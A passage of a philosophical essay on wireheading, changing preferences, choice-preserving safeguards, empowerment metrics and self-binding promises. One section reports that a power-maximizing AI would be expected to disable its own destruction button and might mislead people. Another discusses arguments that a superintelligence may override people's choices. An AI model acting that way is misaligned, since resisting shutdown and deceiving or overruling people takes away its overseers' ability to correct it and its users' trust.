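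The machine could tell Ruth that 99 out of 100 people similar to her rate bliss at 10 once they are in it. That would remove much of her ignorance, but bliss would already have changed everyone who gave those ratings. She would still need to know whether they had learned something about bliss or had merely become people who liked it.

Sobel considers a procedure that might help her find out. An idealised Ruth would live each life in turn, forgetting it before she started the next, then regain all her memories and compare the lives. He doubts that this would work, because remembering a life is very different from living it and the procedure might drive her mad. A simpler version would let Ruth try bliss, then restore her old temperament but leave her the memory. If she then rated bliss at 8, her original 2 was probably a mistake. If she went back to 2, the 10 probably came from the change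 in her. Sobel's worry about memory still applies, since even a vivid memory of bliss may be a poor guide to how it felt.

Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they will become, rather than what the future will be like. This is good advice for a prospective parent, who will have years to find out, but it is less helpful to someone considering permanent, absorbing bliss, because she might never think about who she has become.

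### Wishes that shrink to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster worries about changes in desire that nobody chooses. He discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. It forms without the fox noticing, because wanting something out of reach is frustrating. Elster contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, which can be an exercise of autonomy.

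The fox's problem should be rare in a machine-run utopia, where very little is out of reach. But it could affect Ruth if her bliss were permanent. She could no longer have an ordinary life, and her rating of 1 for it might be like the fox's opinion of the grapes. Elster thought a person's wish can't simply be a product of necessity if she is free to do otherwise. Ruth's contentment would be better evidence if she could leave, although even then the machine might have produced it directly.

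An adaptive preference can be rational. The overview *Transformative Experiences* gives the example of someone who suddenly becomes poor and develops new preferences, which may be rational in her new situation even though she would have been better off never becoming poor. If she has come to love cheap food and free concerts, the machine has no reason to withhold them. It should also end her poverty and then find out what she wants.

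### A man who has to choose what to enjoy

All of these rules assume that the person already has some wishes. Greg Egan's story *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997) is about a man who has almost none. At twelve, Mark has a tumour that floods his brain with a natural opioid and makes him constantly happy. The treatment saves his life but destroys his ability to feel pleasure. Eighteen years later, a biomedical researcher called Durrani fills the damaged parts of his brain with an artificial network built from the combined brain records of 4,000 dead men.

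Durrani expects Mark's own memories to pare the network down until its tastes are his, but this doesn't happen. Mark enjoys everything that any of the 4,000 enjoyed. All food is delicious, everyone he meets is beautiful, and he rates every piece of music at least 18 out of 20. He finds this so empty that he asks Durrani to switch the network off. She offers instead to let him choose what will please him by moving sliders he pictures in his mind. He lowers his rating of some Beethoven from 19 to 10, and the music is still pleasant but no longer moves him.

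Mark can use the sliders to make himself rate any life highly, so the rating he would later give a life can't help him choose one. He relies instead on what he wanted even when he could enjoy nothing, which was a job, a family and ordinary love. He also makes himself crave fruit for his health, and adopts two rules, not to deceive himself and not to hurt anyone. These wishes are mostly about what sort of person to be, and they help him choose even though he has hardly any settled tastes. He asks, "So who should I slaughter?" when he thinks about giving up his attraction to either men or women, because the network has made the two equally strong and his other wishes don't settle which to keep.

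He later chooses to fall in love with a customer called Julia, who leaves him when she learns how he did it. He could make himself happy about this at once, but he leaves the sliders alone and stays hurt. By the end he decides that his position isn't so different from other people's, since everyone builds a life out of inherited tastes and chance. He has a point, but most people can't revise their tastes in an afternoon. If a machine offered everyone Mark's sliders, they would have far more control over their wishes, but they would also have far less to base their choices on.

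### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI companies already have to make a modest version of this decision. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave. It asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", along with the goals behind them and any standards the user takes for granted. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it can say so but should do it the user's way.

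The constitution also asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. The answer changes if the user has said they want to improve their skills. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

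So the constitution starts from the expressed wish, adds information, and uses something close to second-order endorsement to judge reliance. It leaves Claude to weigh these rather than ranking them by a formula. Carroll and colleagues give some reason to think this could work, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when a person changes. But Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always behave as they intend, and it is harder to check whether Claude has used good judgement than whether it has followed a rule.

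The test of reflection also has Ruth's problem when reliance changes the user. A man who starts asking Claude what to say to his wife might be appalled to learn that he will still be doing it in ten years. By then, he might endorse the habit after careful reflection, partly because he no longer remembers how he used to talk to her.

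## How are safeguards that preserve choice meant to work?

A choice-preserving safeguard is meant to ensure that whatever Ruth picks, she can pick something else later. The rules for weighing her wishes were all meant to determine what she really wants, but this kind of safeguard leaves that question open. The most detailed designs come from novels and arguments on internet forums.

Nearly all safeguards that preserve choice require somebody to say yes or no at some point, and the result depends on who that is. Suppose Ruth would choose an ordinary life if asked before she enters bliss, but would choose bliss if asked once she is in it. Anyone who knows this can predict her answer from when she is asked.

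### Making people earn dangerous powers

Yudkowsky's essay "Devil's Offers" (2008) is about the society in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. Its superintelligent machines, the Sophotechs, will do almost anything an adult asks, including rewriting the adult's brain, and its first law permits every peaceful activity. When the hero, Phaethon, comes of age, his father warns him that an adult can delete his own judgement or free will in one rash moment. Nobody may then cure him by force. Young people must pass a test before they get these powers, and most in Phaethon's family don't take it until their eighties. Because the test is taken only once, it can't protect someone from a rash decision two hundred years later.

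Yudkowsky thinks the Sophotechs do harm by handing people temptations they could never have reached by themselves. He would have the machine stop helping people alter their own brains. Anyone who wanted to do so would have to study neuroscience until they could do it themselves, and nobody would tell them where the pleasure centres were. For the most dangerous changes, they might have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, without textbooks. He hopes that by the time people are clever enough to make such changes, they will also see why they shouldn't.

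This safeguard would stop most impulsive requests, but it would be weak against wireheading. Olds found a rat's pleasure centre by accident, and people in Williams's novel find their own even though Prime Intellect won't look for them. Yudkowsky concedes that some pleasure centres would be fairly easy to stimulate.

His commenters found other weaknesses. Knowing how to change a brain is easier than knowing how to repair a change that has gone wrong. Being able to recreate a power from scratch is also weak evidence that someone will use it well. Without textbooks, people would have to repeat one another's mistakes, some of them fatal. The rule would also be unfair, because it would give bliss to gifted neuroscientists and withhold it from someone too miserable to study, who may have much more to gain.

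### Waiting first

A simpler idea from the same discussion is to make people take their time. One commenter would allow a dangerous choice only after a person had spent ten hours in a row, or even a tenth of their life, on it without changing their mind. Another points out that people usually build up to suicide, and would have them be just as deliberate about modifying their own minds.

Delays seem to help against impulses. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that laws making Americans wait a few days for a handgun reduce gun suicides by 7 to 11%. A waiting period also means that Ruth decides before bliss has changed her, although she has to guess what bliss is like.

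But a waiting period doesn't stop someone whose wish is settled. The woman who calmly asked for permanent, absorbing bliss will ask for it again after the ten hours. And if people can restart the clock as often as they like, an immortal who is sometimes tempted only has to stay tempted for ten hours once to get permanent bliss. Delay is also cruel to someone in severe pain. It would make sense to require longer waits for changes that are harder to undo, so that a day of bliss or a painkiller needs no wait.

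### Trials that end by themselves

A commenter on "Devil's Offers" proposes that changes to the mind work like changes to the screen resolution in Windows XP, which were undone after a few seconds unless the user confirmed them. If the new setting turned the screen black, the user couldn't find the button to confirm it, so the computer went back to the old one.

The trial ends unless the person confirms, so it works best when the bliss is most absorbing, even though that looks like the worst case. A woman too absorbed to think of leaving would not think to confirm either, and her trial would end on time. Milder bliss is more dangerous because it leaves the person able to press the button, and Ruth would press it at once. Another commenter explains that a trial is a good way to test a change in someone's abilities, but a change in what they want also alters the standard by which they judge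 the trial.

The remedy is to end the trial before asking Ruth to choose, as with the widow's week of relief from grief. Ruth would then answer as her old self, but with a memory of bliss. For this to work, the machine has to restore her wants as well as her mood. If Robinson and Berridge are right that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, a person could come out of bliss looking sober and holding the same opinions, but no longer be the self who went in because she now has a craving.

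Yudkowsky worries about people who ignore a machine's warning because they think they can always go back. If the change removes the wish to go back, one mistake is enough to make it permanent. A trial that ends by default avoids this danger, but only if the person can't extend it while the change is in effect.

### Consent that runs out

In a stand-alone version of the epilogue to Alexander Wales's web novel *Worth the Candle*, an all-powerful mind called the Authority replaces the world's institutions within minutes. It sends everyone a polite representative, who usually asks before changing anything. One tells a farmer that his consent to bodily improvements lasts only a limited time, and that she will ask again before making others. People can also consent to pain, and can withdraw that consent at any moment for any reason. In the harshest of the new "heavens", where people can injure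 and kill one another, anyone who withdraws consent has to leave.

The Authority would therefore rescue a climber dying on Everest who shouts that they regret the whole thing. One reader complains that people aren't really staking anything if they can take it back. Another replies that a person could ask the Authority to read their mind and check whether they would ever take it back. Most climbers probably would, and they would have to accept that they had never really been risking their lives.

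Letting people withdraw consent is a good safeguard against pain, because someone in agony has every reason to withdraw it, but it is nearly useless against bliss. If the machine asks Ruth each year, while she is still in bliss, whether she wants to continue, she will say yes every time. She would need to come out before each renewal, which turns the arrangement into a series of trial periods.

Wales's story also shows that the timing of a question can affect the answer even when nobody's values have changed. The Authority won't read minds without permission, but it asks for permission only where it expects to get it. A teacher with a bad leg refuses treatment when a representative first offers it. Later in the conversation she offers again, and he says, "You're asking because you think I'll say yes." She admits it, and he does say yes. A machine that predicts people this well could often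 get a particular answer by waiting to ask until the person was in the right mood. Fixing the dates of the check-ins in advance would prevent this.

### Going back to a saved self

Tamsin Leake's utopian story *everything is okay* led to a discussion of people who alter their own minds, go mad and suffer terribly. One commenter would pick three trusted people, such as a partner, a mother and a best friend, who could restore a saved copy of the commenter's earlier mind if all three agreed, even if the mad self protested. As a further check, the machine could briefly revive the saved copy and let it make the final decision.

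Leake asks what happens if the three can't agree and the person goes on suffering. The commenter suggests a majority of two. Leake would rather leave the decision to Elua, the story's benevolent machine, which would let people try things and restore them from a backup if they seemed to be suffering too much. The commenter would accept that from a machine as good as Elua, but otherwise distrusts any central system with enormous power. The commenter also doubts that anyone could list in advance every condition for a rescue, because running a changed mind may be the only way to find out what some changes do to it.

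These proposals were meant for people in torment, and they work less well for Ruth. Leake's rule would never apply to her, because she isn't suffering. Her friends might bring her back, but perhaps only because they missed her, and if they had gone into bliss themselves they would probably leave her there. The saved copy would certainly bring her back, since it still prefers an ordinary life. But it has never experienced bliss, so it would give the same answer Ruth gave before she went in, however good bliss had turned out to be.

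Restoring the copy would also delete everything that had happened to her since it was made. That is a small loss after a week, but after a century in some milder kind of bliss, with new friends and memories, it would be close to killing someone. Giving her back her old temperament and leaving her memories alone would be much better.

Leake mentions a friend who took LSD and felt terrible for the rest of the day. The friend is now glad to have tried it, but Leake suspects they would have strongly disagreed that day. This is nearly the reverse of Ruth's case, because here the person in the altered state wants to leave it. Rescuing the friend would have spared them a bad afternoon but deprived them of an experience they came to value. So people can be too quick to leave an experience while they are in it, as well as too eager to stay.

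There is still a good reason to let the restored Ruth decide, even if bliss isn't bad. She can go back next week if leaving was a mistake, but if the blissful Ruth is wrong to stay, no later self will want to correct the mistake. This argument assumes that there is an earlier self to restore. For someone who has been in bliss since early childhood, the machine would have to invent a sober adult, and by choosing her temperament it would largely choose her answer.

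### A floor under suffering

Leake would keep one absolute limit, whatever anyone's friends decide: "sorry, you can't go to sufficiently bad hell". The machine applies this limit without asking anyone, so it doesn't have to choose which version of a person should answer. The limit also protects people who have completely lost their judgement.

It is hard to decide where the floor should be. A commenter on "Devil's Offers" would have the machine refuse to help with choices whose results would predictably horrify the people affected, such as being tortured forever, being completely destroyed or losing their sense of boredom. People could still carry out these choices by their own efforts. Another commenter asks whether choosing to be cut off from friendship forever would count, and how anyone could tell. Losing one's sense of boredom needn't hurt, so it is presumably on the list because people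 who can't get bored may never leave whatever they are doing. Preventing that takes a different rule from a floor on suffering.

Written minimum protections may also have gaps. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) imagines a separate utopia for each person, with a few shared rules such as a ban on unwanted torture. In the comments, Thomas Cederborg describes a case in which Bob's personal AI has a duty to punish a heretic called Steve. The rules forbid the AI to torture anyone, and any mind it creates must enthusiastically consent to existing. So the AI creates a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist. This version consents, then suffers terribly because of how his mind works, although nobody tortures him. The real Steve, who regards him as a version of himself, would be horrified.

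Roko suggests backing up consent with a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable, which would close that gap. Cederborg expects a machine cleverer than the people who wrote the rules to find another gap, and would rather prevent machines from wanting to hurt people. That expectation seems right for a hostile machine, but a benevolent one wouldn't look for gaps, so an imprecise limit on misery might be good enough.

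Even a perfect floor wouldn't help Ruth, who is as far above it as anyone can be. The equivalent safeguard for her is a cap on bliss. The machine could set the cap at the point where a person can no longer consider leaving, and it needn't limit how good she feels.

### Counting options in bits

If preserving choice is the aim, it would help to measure how much choice a person has left. Empowerment is the best-known attempt. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information that a line can carry. Here the line runs from what a person does to what happens next:

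E(s) = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

In the formula, s is the person's present situation, A is her actions and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing her actions reduces the uncertainty about what happens. p(a) is the probability that she takes each action, and the formula uses the probabilities that make I largest.

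Suppose Ruth can move house or stay, and can take up the cello or not, and that each of the four combinations leads to a different outcome. The mutual information I between her actions and the outcome is largest if she is equally likely to choose any of the four. The uncertainty about the outcome is then log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits, and knowing her actions removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. In bliss with no way out, everything she does leads to the same state, so there is no uncertainty to remove and her empowerment is 0.

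Suppose the bliss has an exit, and Ruth can choose on each of two days to be in or out. She could be in on both days, the first only, the second only, or neither. These four possible histories give her 2 bits of empowerment again. (If only her state at the end of the second day counted, there would be two outcomes and 1 bit.) If she never uses the exit, no information passes from her choices to the world, but the score is still 2 bits because the formula is based on the most informative way she could behave. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explain that this imagined behaviour is used to score her situation and doesn't predict what she will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise calls empowerment a measure of possibility.

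Empowerment therefore measures the options available to a person, not her ability to take them. A machine could keep everyone's empowerment score high by providing a way out that nobody was able to use. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly warns that present-day AI may preserve the outward signs of choice while weakening people's capacity to choose.

The options needn't be worth having, either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two robots that could assist a person with four possible goals over three steps. One blocks all four goals but lets her play with a board of seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other freezes the switches but lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A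 machine that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, leaving her much like Raz's Man in the Pit, who has only trivial choices.

### Measuring whether people can use their options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of power that allows for human error. For each of a wide range of goals a person might have, it estimates the probability C that she would reach the goal if she tried. The machine doesn't need to know which goal she actually has. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham define her power in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the sum of C<sup>ζ</sup> over all the goals. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which makes a reliable option count for more than several doubtful ones.

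The two measures give different scores once Ruth has trouble using the exit. The table treats her four possible two-day histories as her goals. For simplicity, it omits the discount that Heitzig and Potham apply to goals that take time to reach.

| Ruth's situation | Empowerment | Power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss with no exit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Bliss with an exit she could easily use if she tried | 2 bits | 2 bits |
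| Bliss with an exit that would defeat her nine times in ten | 2 bits | 0.04 bits |

In the last row, she is certain to achieve two days of bliss if that is her goal, and has a 10% chance of achieving each of the other three goals. The sum is 1 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.03, or about 0.04 bits. The power measure would therefore have detected the problem of the woman with the thalamic electrode, who begged for limits and couldn't keep to them. It would miss a Ruth who could easily leave but never wants to, because it measures only what she could achieve if she tried.

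A machine that tried to increase people's power would limit the length of its menus, because people choose badly from very long ones. It would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, asking once raises their chance of getting what they meant from about 89% to 96%, by Heitzig and Potham's formula, which includes a small penalty for delay. Asking twice does slightly worse than asking once because it takes longer. Confirmation only catches mistaken orders, so it wouldn't stop someone who means the order.

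The machine would also tend not to give people the means to harm themselves. If it gives weight to someone's future power, it supplies such means only when it estimates that she most probably won't use them that way. Heitzig and Potham chose their settings so that no gain to one person can make up for taking away another's last binary choice, although large gains to two or more people could. A machine like this would presumably refuse to give anyone permanent bliss, because it would leave them with no power.

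Heitzig and Potham also expect the machine to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. By Pettit's standard it would be a master, even if an unusually generous one. It has also barely been tested. In all five training runs of the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go, but the experiment took place on a small grid.

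### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to help programmers by writing less. Coding assistants often produce a long block of code that includes a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The researchers took existing programs, stopped at a random point, and used a second model to estimate how probable the next stretch of code was. They trained the assistant to write only the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a set threshold. The assistant therefore fills in the obvious code and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

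Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would enjoy using the new one more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, while the ordinary one made 333. People accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study was small and used only puzzles from programming competitions, but it suggests that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, which is encouraging given the evidence that chatbots usually recommend something anyway.

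The method would go badly wrong with Ruth. It treats any action a person would predictably take as a chore to do for them, and Ellis and colleagues hope future assistants will carry out these actions automatically. Ruth's request for another year of bliss is highly predictable, so such an assistant would renew her bliss without asking.

Protecting one person's options can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in thousands of layouts of a small grid world. Helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's aims and abilities. Such conflicts needn't arise between two people in bliss, but they will among people who want to live, work and marry in the same town.

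### Whether the machine may refuse

Some of these safeguards end with the machine refusing a request from a calm, well-informed adult. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued for the harm principle, which says that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, never just for that person's own good. The first law in *The Golden Age* is similar, and Phaethon's father says its drawback is having to stand by while good people destroy themselves.

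Mill did allow one kind of interference. If someone starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. Feinberg developed this into a theory of soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under his theory, other people may delay someone long enough to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary, but must let the person go ahead if it is. Waiting periods and short trials are easy to justify under this theory.

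Some AI designers take a similar approach. Under the rules in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should make the risks clear and then respect the user's choice in matters that are the user's to decide. For AI that handles people's brain data, *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends warning users or suggesting something less invasive instead of blocking them. It calls this soft paternalism as well, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, although a warning doesn't override anyone's choice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may go further and resist a user's wishes for the sake of their flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing, but leaves both questions open.

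Yudkowsky thinks a benevolent superintelligence may go further. He used to believe it should offer people many options and do as they asked, but he now suspects he held this view because it was easy to defend in public. In his view, people are poor judges of their own choices. They have learned to distrust paternalism from governments, whose members are just as foolish as they are, have bad incentives and are drawn to power. He thinks a kind superintelligence would have none of these faults. He compares people who insist on choosing for themselves to someone he knows who drives across the country because he is afraid of flying, though flying is safer. He adds that people don't consider gravity tyrannical, though it keeps them on Earth without their consent.

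The comparison with gravity is weak because a machine that withholds a power has decided to do so and could later decide differently, which gravity can't. One of his commenters raises a more serious problem. If the answer to every disagreement is that the machine is wiser, there is no point in discussing what it should do. But if its designers build it to match their own moral intuitions, everyone else has good reason to worry about those intuitions.

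Another commenter argues that a permissive machine can accommodate any stricter arrangement, because people who want fewer options can ask it to withhold them. Yudkowsky replies that Phaethon could have asked for such protection but was too proud, and that many people would be equally stupid. He thinks it is cruel to let them suffer something worse than death for that fault alone.

His case is strongest where the machine only avoids mentioning permanent bliss. A standing offer can itself do harm, so this silence may spare people some trouble, and it takes nothing from them. His case is much weaker against the woman who thought of permanent bliss herself, waited, tried it, came out, and calmly asked for it again, because soft paternalism offers no further grounds for refusing her.

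Even Mill might have refused a woman who asked the machine for permanent bliss. He held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all further use of it. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) draws from this the general principle that paternalism is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts. That principle gives the machine a reason to refuse to make the woman's bliss permanent, but not to refuse the bliss itself. The machine could give her as many years of it as she liked and bring her out for an hour between years, with her old temperament and memories, to ask whether she wanted another.

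Dworkin's principle would also rule out some choices that many people want to allow, such as a healthy person's decision to die. Someone who wants permanent bliss can fairly ask why she may choose death but not that. The best reply is that the refusal takes away only an hour of bliss a year, about a ten-thousandth of her time. If she says that hour is exactly what she wants to be rid of, the machine would have to overrule her, which would be hard paternalism, though to a very small degree.

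## Can a person be held to a safety setting they chose earlier?

The machine could more easily justify overruling the woman who wants permanent bliss if she herself had asked for the yearly hour outside it. It would then be holding her to her own terms instead of imposing its own. Many people would probably choose such terms.

Suppose Nadia has had a few days of bliss. She enjoyed them, but she doesn't want bliss to take over her life. On Monday she tells the machine to refuse if she asks for it on Tuesday. On Tuesday she asks anyway, and tells the machine to ignore what she said on Monday. The machine has to refuse one of these requests. It can't avoid this by always following a person's latest wish, because on Monday she asked it not to follow her later one.

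The granting rule conflicted with the open-choice rule in the request for permanent bliss. Nadia's requests conflict with each other, so no machine can grant every wish, even in a society that doesn't care whether people keep their options open.

Nadia could avoid the clash by asking the machine on Monday to remove Tuesday's craving before she feels it. She would then never ask for release, and the machine would never have to refuse her. But this would bind her more tightly than a refusal would. If the machine refused her on Tuesday, she could argue with it, and might have a good argument, but she wouldn't argue for release if she no longer wanted it.

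### Why people want locks

One common reason for wanting a lock is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz worked out how this kind of bias leads people to abandon their own plans. Suppose another day of bliss is worth 10 to Nadia while it lasts but leaves her 15 worse off the day after, because she has missed things she cares about. Suppose also that she counts anything later than now at half its value.

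| When Nadia decides about Tuesday | Pleasure | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | −2.5 |
| On Tuesday | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | +2.5 |

On Monday both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she halves both and decides against the bliss. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so she halves only the harm and decides in favour, though she has learned nothing new. She would give up as much as 2.5 on Monday to have a lock, and the same amount on Tuesday to get rid of it.

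Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. If Nadia halved the value of things for each day of waiting, the bliss would be worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 on Tuesday and 5 − 3.75 = 1.25 on Monday. She would plan to have it and then have it, so she would have no use for a lock. With present bias and no lock, she takes the bliss on Tuesday and resolves to stop on Wednesday, when she faces the same choice again. After a hundred days she is 500 worse off, counting every day equally, although she never planned to have bliss the next day.

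We can conclude from the sums only that Nadia disagrees with herself. To argue that she is right on Monday, when she treats the pleasure and the drawback alike, someone has to assume that people ought to count every day of their lives equally. That is a plausible claim about how to live, though a person who always acted on it might spend her life preparing for days she never let herself enjoy. Monday's figures could also be wrong, because Nadia isn't in bliss when she values it at 10 and may have forgotten how good it was.

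In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) admits to this kind of bias. He believes that someone setting an alarm clock appreciates how unpleasant it will be to get up. But he notices that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that might prefer to stay in bed "goes unrepresented". Likewise, when philosophers write about bliss, the self that might prefer to stay in it is unrepresented.

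### The case for keeping people to their word

The usual model for self-binding is Ulysses. Schelling's essay *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) opens with the passage from Homer in which Ulysses is told how to sail past the Sirens. Men who listen to the Sirens die on their beach. Ulysses must stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, have them tie him to the ship. If he begs them to untie him, they must tie him tighter. Hardly anyone thinks the crew wrong him by refusing.

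In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster thinks Ulysses is not fully rational, since a fully rational man wouldn't need to be tied to the mast, but not simply at the mercy of his desires either, because he knows he will be weak and plans for it. Elster adds that self-binding has to set something going in the outside world. A private resolution doesn't count, because the person can drop it when the temptation comes. By this standard, the machine would be an excellent means of self-binding, since nobody could bribe it or wear it down.

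Most changes in what people want don't require them to restrain themselves in advance. A traveller who expects to want to watch a film in the evening makes sure that her hotel room has a television. Schelling expects the same of himself but asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected, because he wants to stop himself from acting on that later wish.

Schelling asks what other people should do if they promise to hold someone to an earlier choice and that person later releases them from the promise. He finds that in familiar cases they usually side with the earlier self. If a man has asked his friends to stop him from driving home drunk, they feel answerable to the sober man who will want an explanation the next day. His most extreme example is Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. After the whale has taken Ahab's leg, three sailors hold him down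 while the blacksmith burns the wound closed with a red-hot iron. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them to stop. They ignore him, and he bears them no grudge afterwards.

Ahab never asked the sailors to hold him, so his case supports overruling people better than it supports holding them to their word. The case is convincing because his terror lasts only a few minutes and he has no complaint afterward. Nadia would probably be grateful too on Wednesday, once the temptation had passed and she had avoided the consequences of giving in.

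Schelling doesn't think the stricter self always deserves help. He mentions anorexia, where most people stop sympathizing with self-denial, and attempts to quit smoking so hopeless that giving in would be better than failing forever. So a request for a lock isn't automatically reasonable, and the machine still needs some way to tell which self to side with.

Frankfurt's account of the will offers a test for choosing between Nadia's desires on Monday and Tuesday. If she craves bliss on Tuesday and still wishes she didn't, she is like his unwilling addict, and the lock helps her act on the desire she sides with. The machine could ask her whether she wants the craving to move her. But she may say yes because she has decided she was too strict on Monday. She would then have endorsed her desires on both days, and Frankfurt's test would give the machine no way to choose between them.

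### Whether Nadia can let herself off

Thomas Hobbes would have said that Nadia can't bind herself at all. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that a sovereign isn't subject to the civil law because he can repeal any law that troubles him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes his general principle, "he that can bind can release". He concluded from it that someone bound only to himself is not bound. Rousseau called a similar idea a maxim of civil right, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*.

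The philosopher Marcus Singer revived the argument in 1959. He reasoned that a duty to someone gives that person a right, which she can waive. If she owed a duty to herself, she could therefore release herself from it, but nobody can do that with a real duty. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself, and that a promise to oneself is only a firm intention phrased as a promise.

Connie Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, replies that being able to release someone from an obligation is different from having done it. If a friend owes Nadia $5, she can cancel the debt whenever she likes, but he still owes it until she does. Rosati thinks the same is true of a promise to oneself. In her view, self-promises matter because people use them to keep effective authority over their own lives. She sees a harder problem in telling whether someone has broken a self-promise or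 cancelled it, as when Nadia simply takes the bliss on Tuesday.

Daniel Muñoz (2020), in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, compares such duties to a locked door that unlocks itself if anyone tries to go through. He also shows that Hobbes's principle isn't a truth of logic, because being allowed to make something permissible doesn't make it permissible already. For example, a man may be free to ask his neighbour for her bicycle, and to ride it once she agrees, but he may not ride it before he has asked.

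But Muñoz accepts that a duty people can waive so easily gives them no reason to comply. He thinks a reason for doing something can't depend on whether the person decides to do it, and Nadia's duty disappears as soon as she decides not to comply. So her promise to herself may be real, but it gives her no reason to stay out of bliss.

Some philosophers think release takes more than a change of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Yuliya Kanygina's example of Linda, a diabetic who wants cake and tells herself that a piece or two can't hurt. Because Linda knows the risks and is being careless, Kanygina thinks she hasn't released herself from her duty to look after her health and is right to feel guilty later. Janis Schaab describes someone who has promised herself to save for a laptop and then learns that she is getting a pay rise, which gives her a good reason to release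 herself from the promise. On this view, Nadia's release on Tuesday counts only if she has thought about it properly.

The machine's involvement changes the problem, because it has promised Nadia that it will refuse her. But a version of Hobbes's point still applies, since the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. If somebody has promised Nadia a lift from the airport, she can tell him not to bother. By the same rule, on Tuesday she could release the machine from its promise.

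Muñoz mentions two ways around this, both from the philosopher Daniel Kading. A person can promise not to release herself, or she can give the right of release to someone else. If Nadia gives that right to her sister on Monday, she cannot release herself on Tuesday, and Hobbes's argument no longer applies. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* describes a looser arrangement, in which a person owes something to someone else but keeps the power to release herself. That might suit someone who wants encouragement more than a binding commitment.

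### When the person has changed

Parfit's Russian nobleman also gives someone else, his wife, the power to release him from his commitment. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the case from *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he is afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

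Parfit thinks she can reasonably say that the man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. On his view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological links such as memories and intentions, and the links can be strong or weak. He had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that weak links can make a past commitment less binding.

Beck objects that Parfit's rules count against the lock as well as for it. Parfit also holds that one self's promise can't bind another. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has given away somebody else's land. If he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that she has had twenty years to change too, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise. She may also now be the Russian's widow, because the self she made her marriage vows to is gone.

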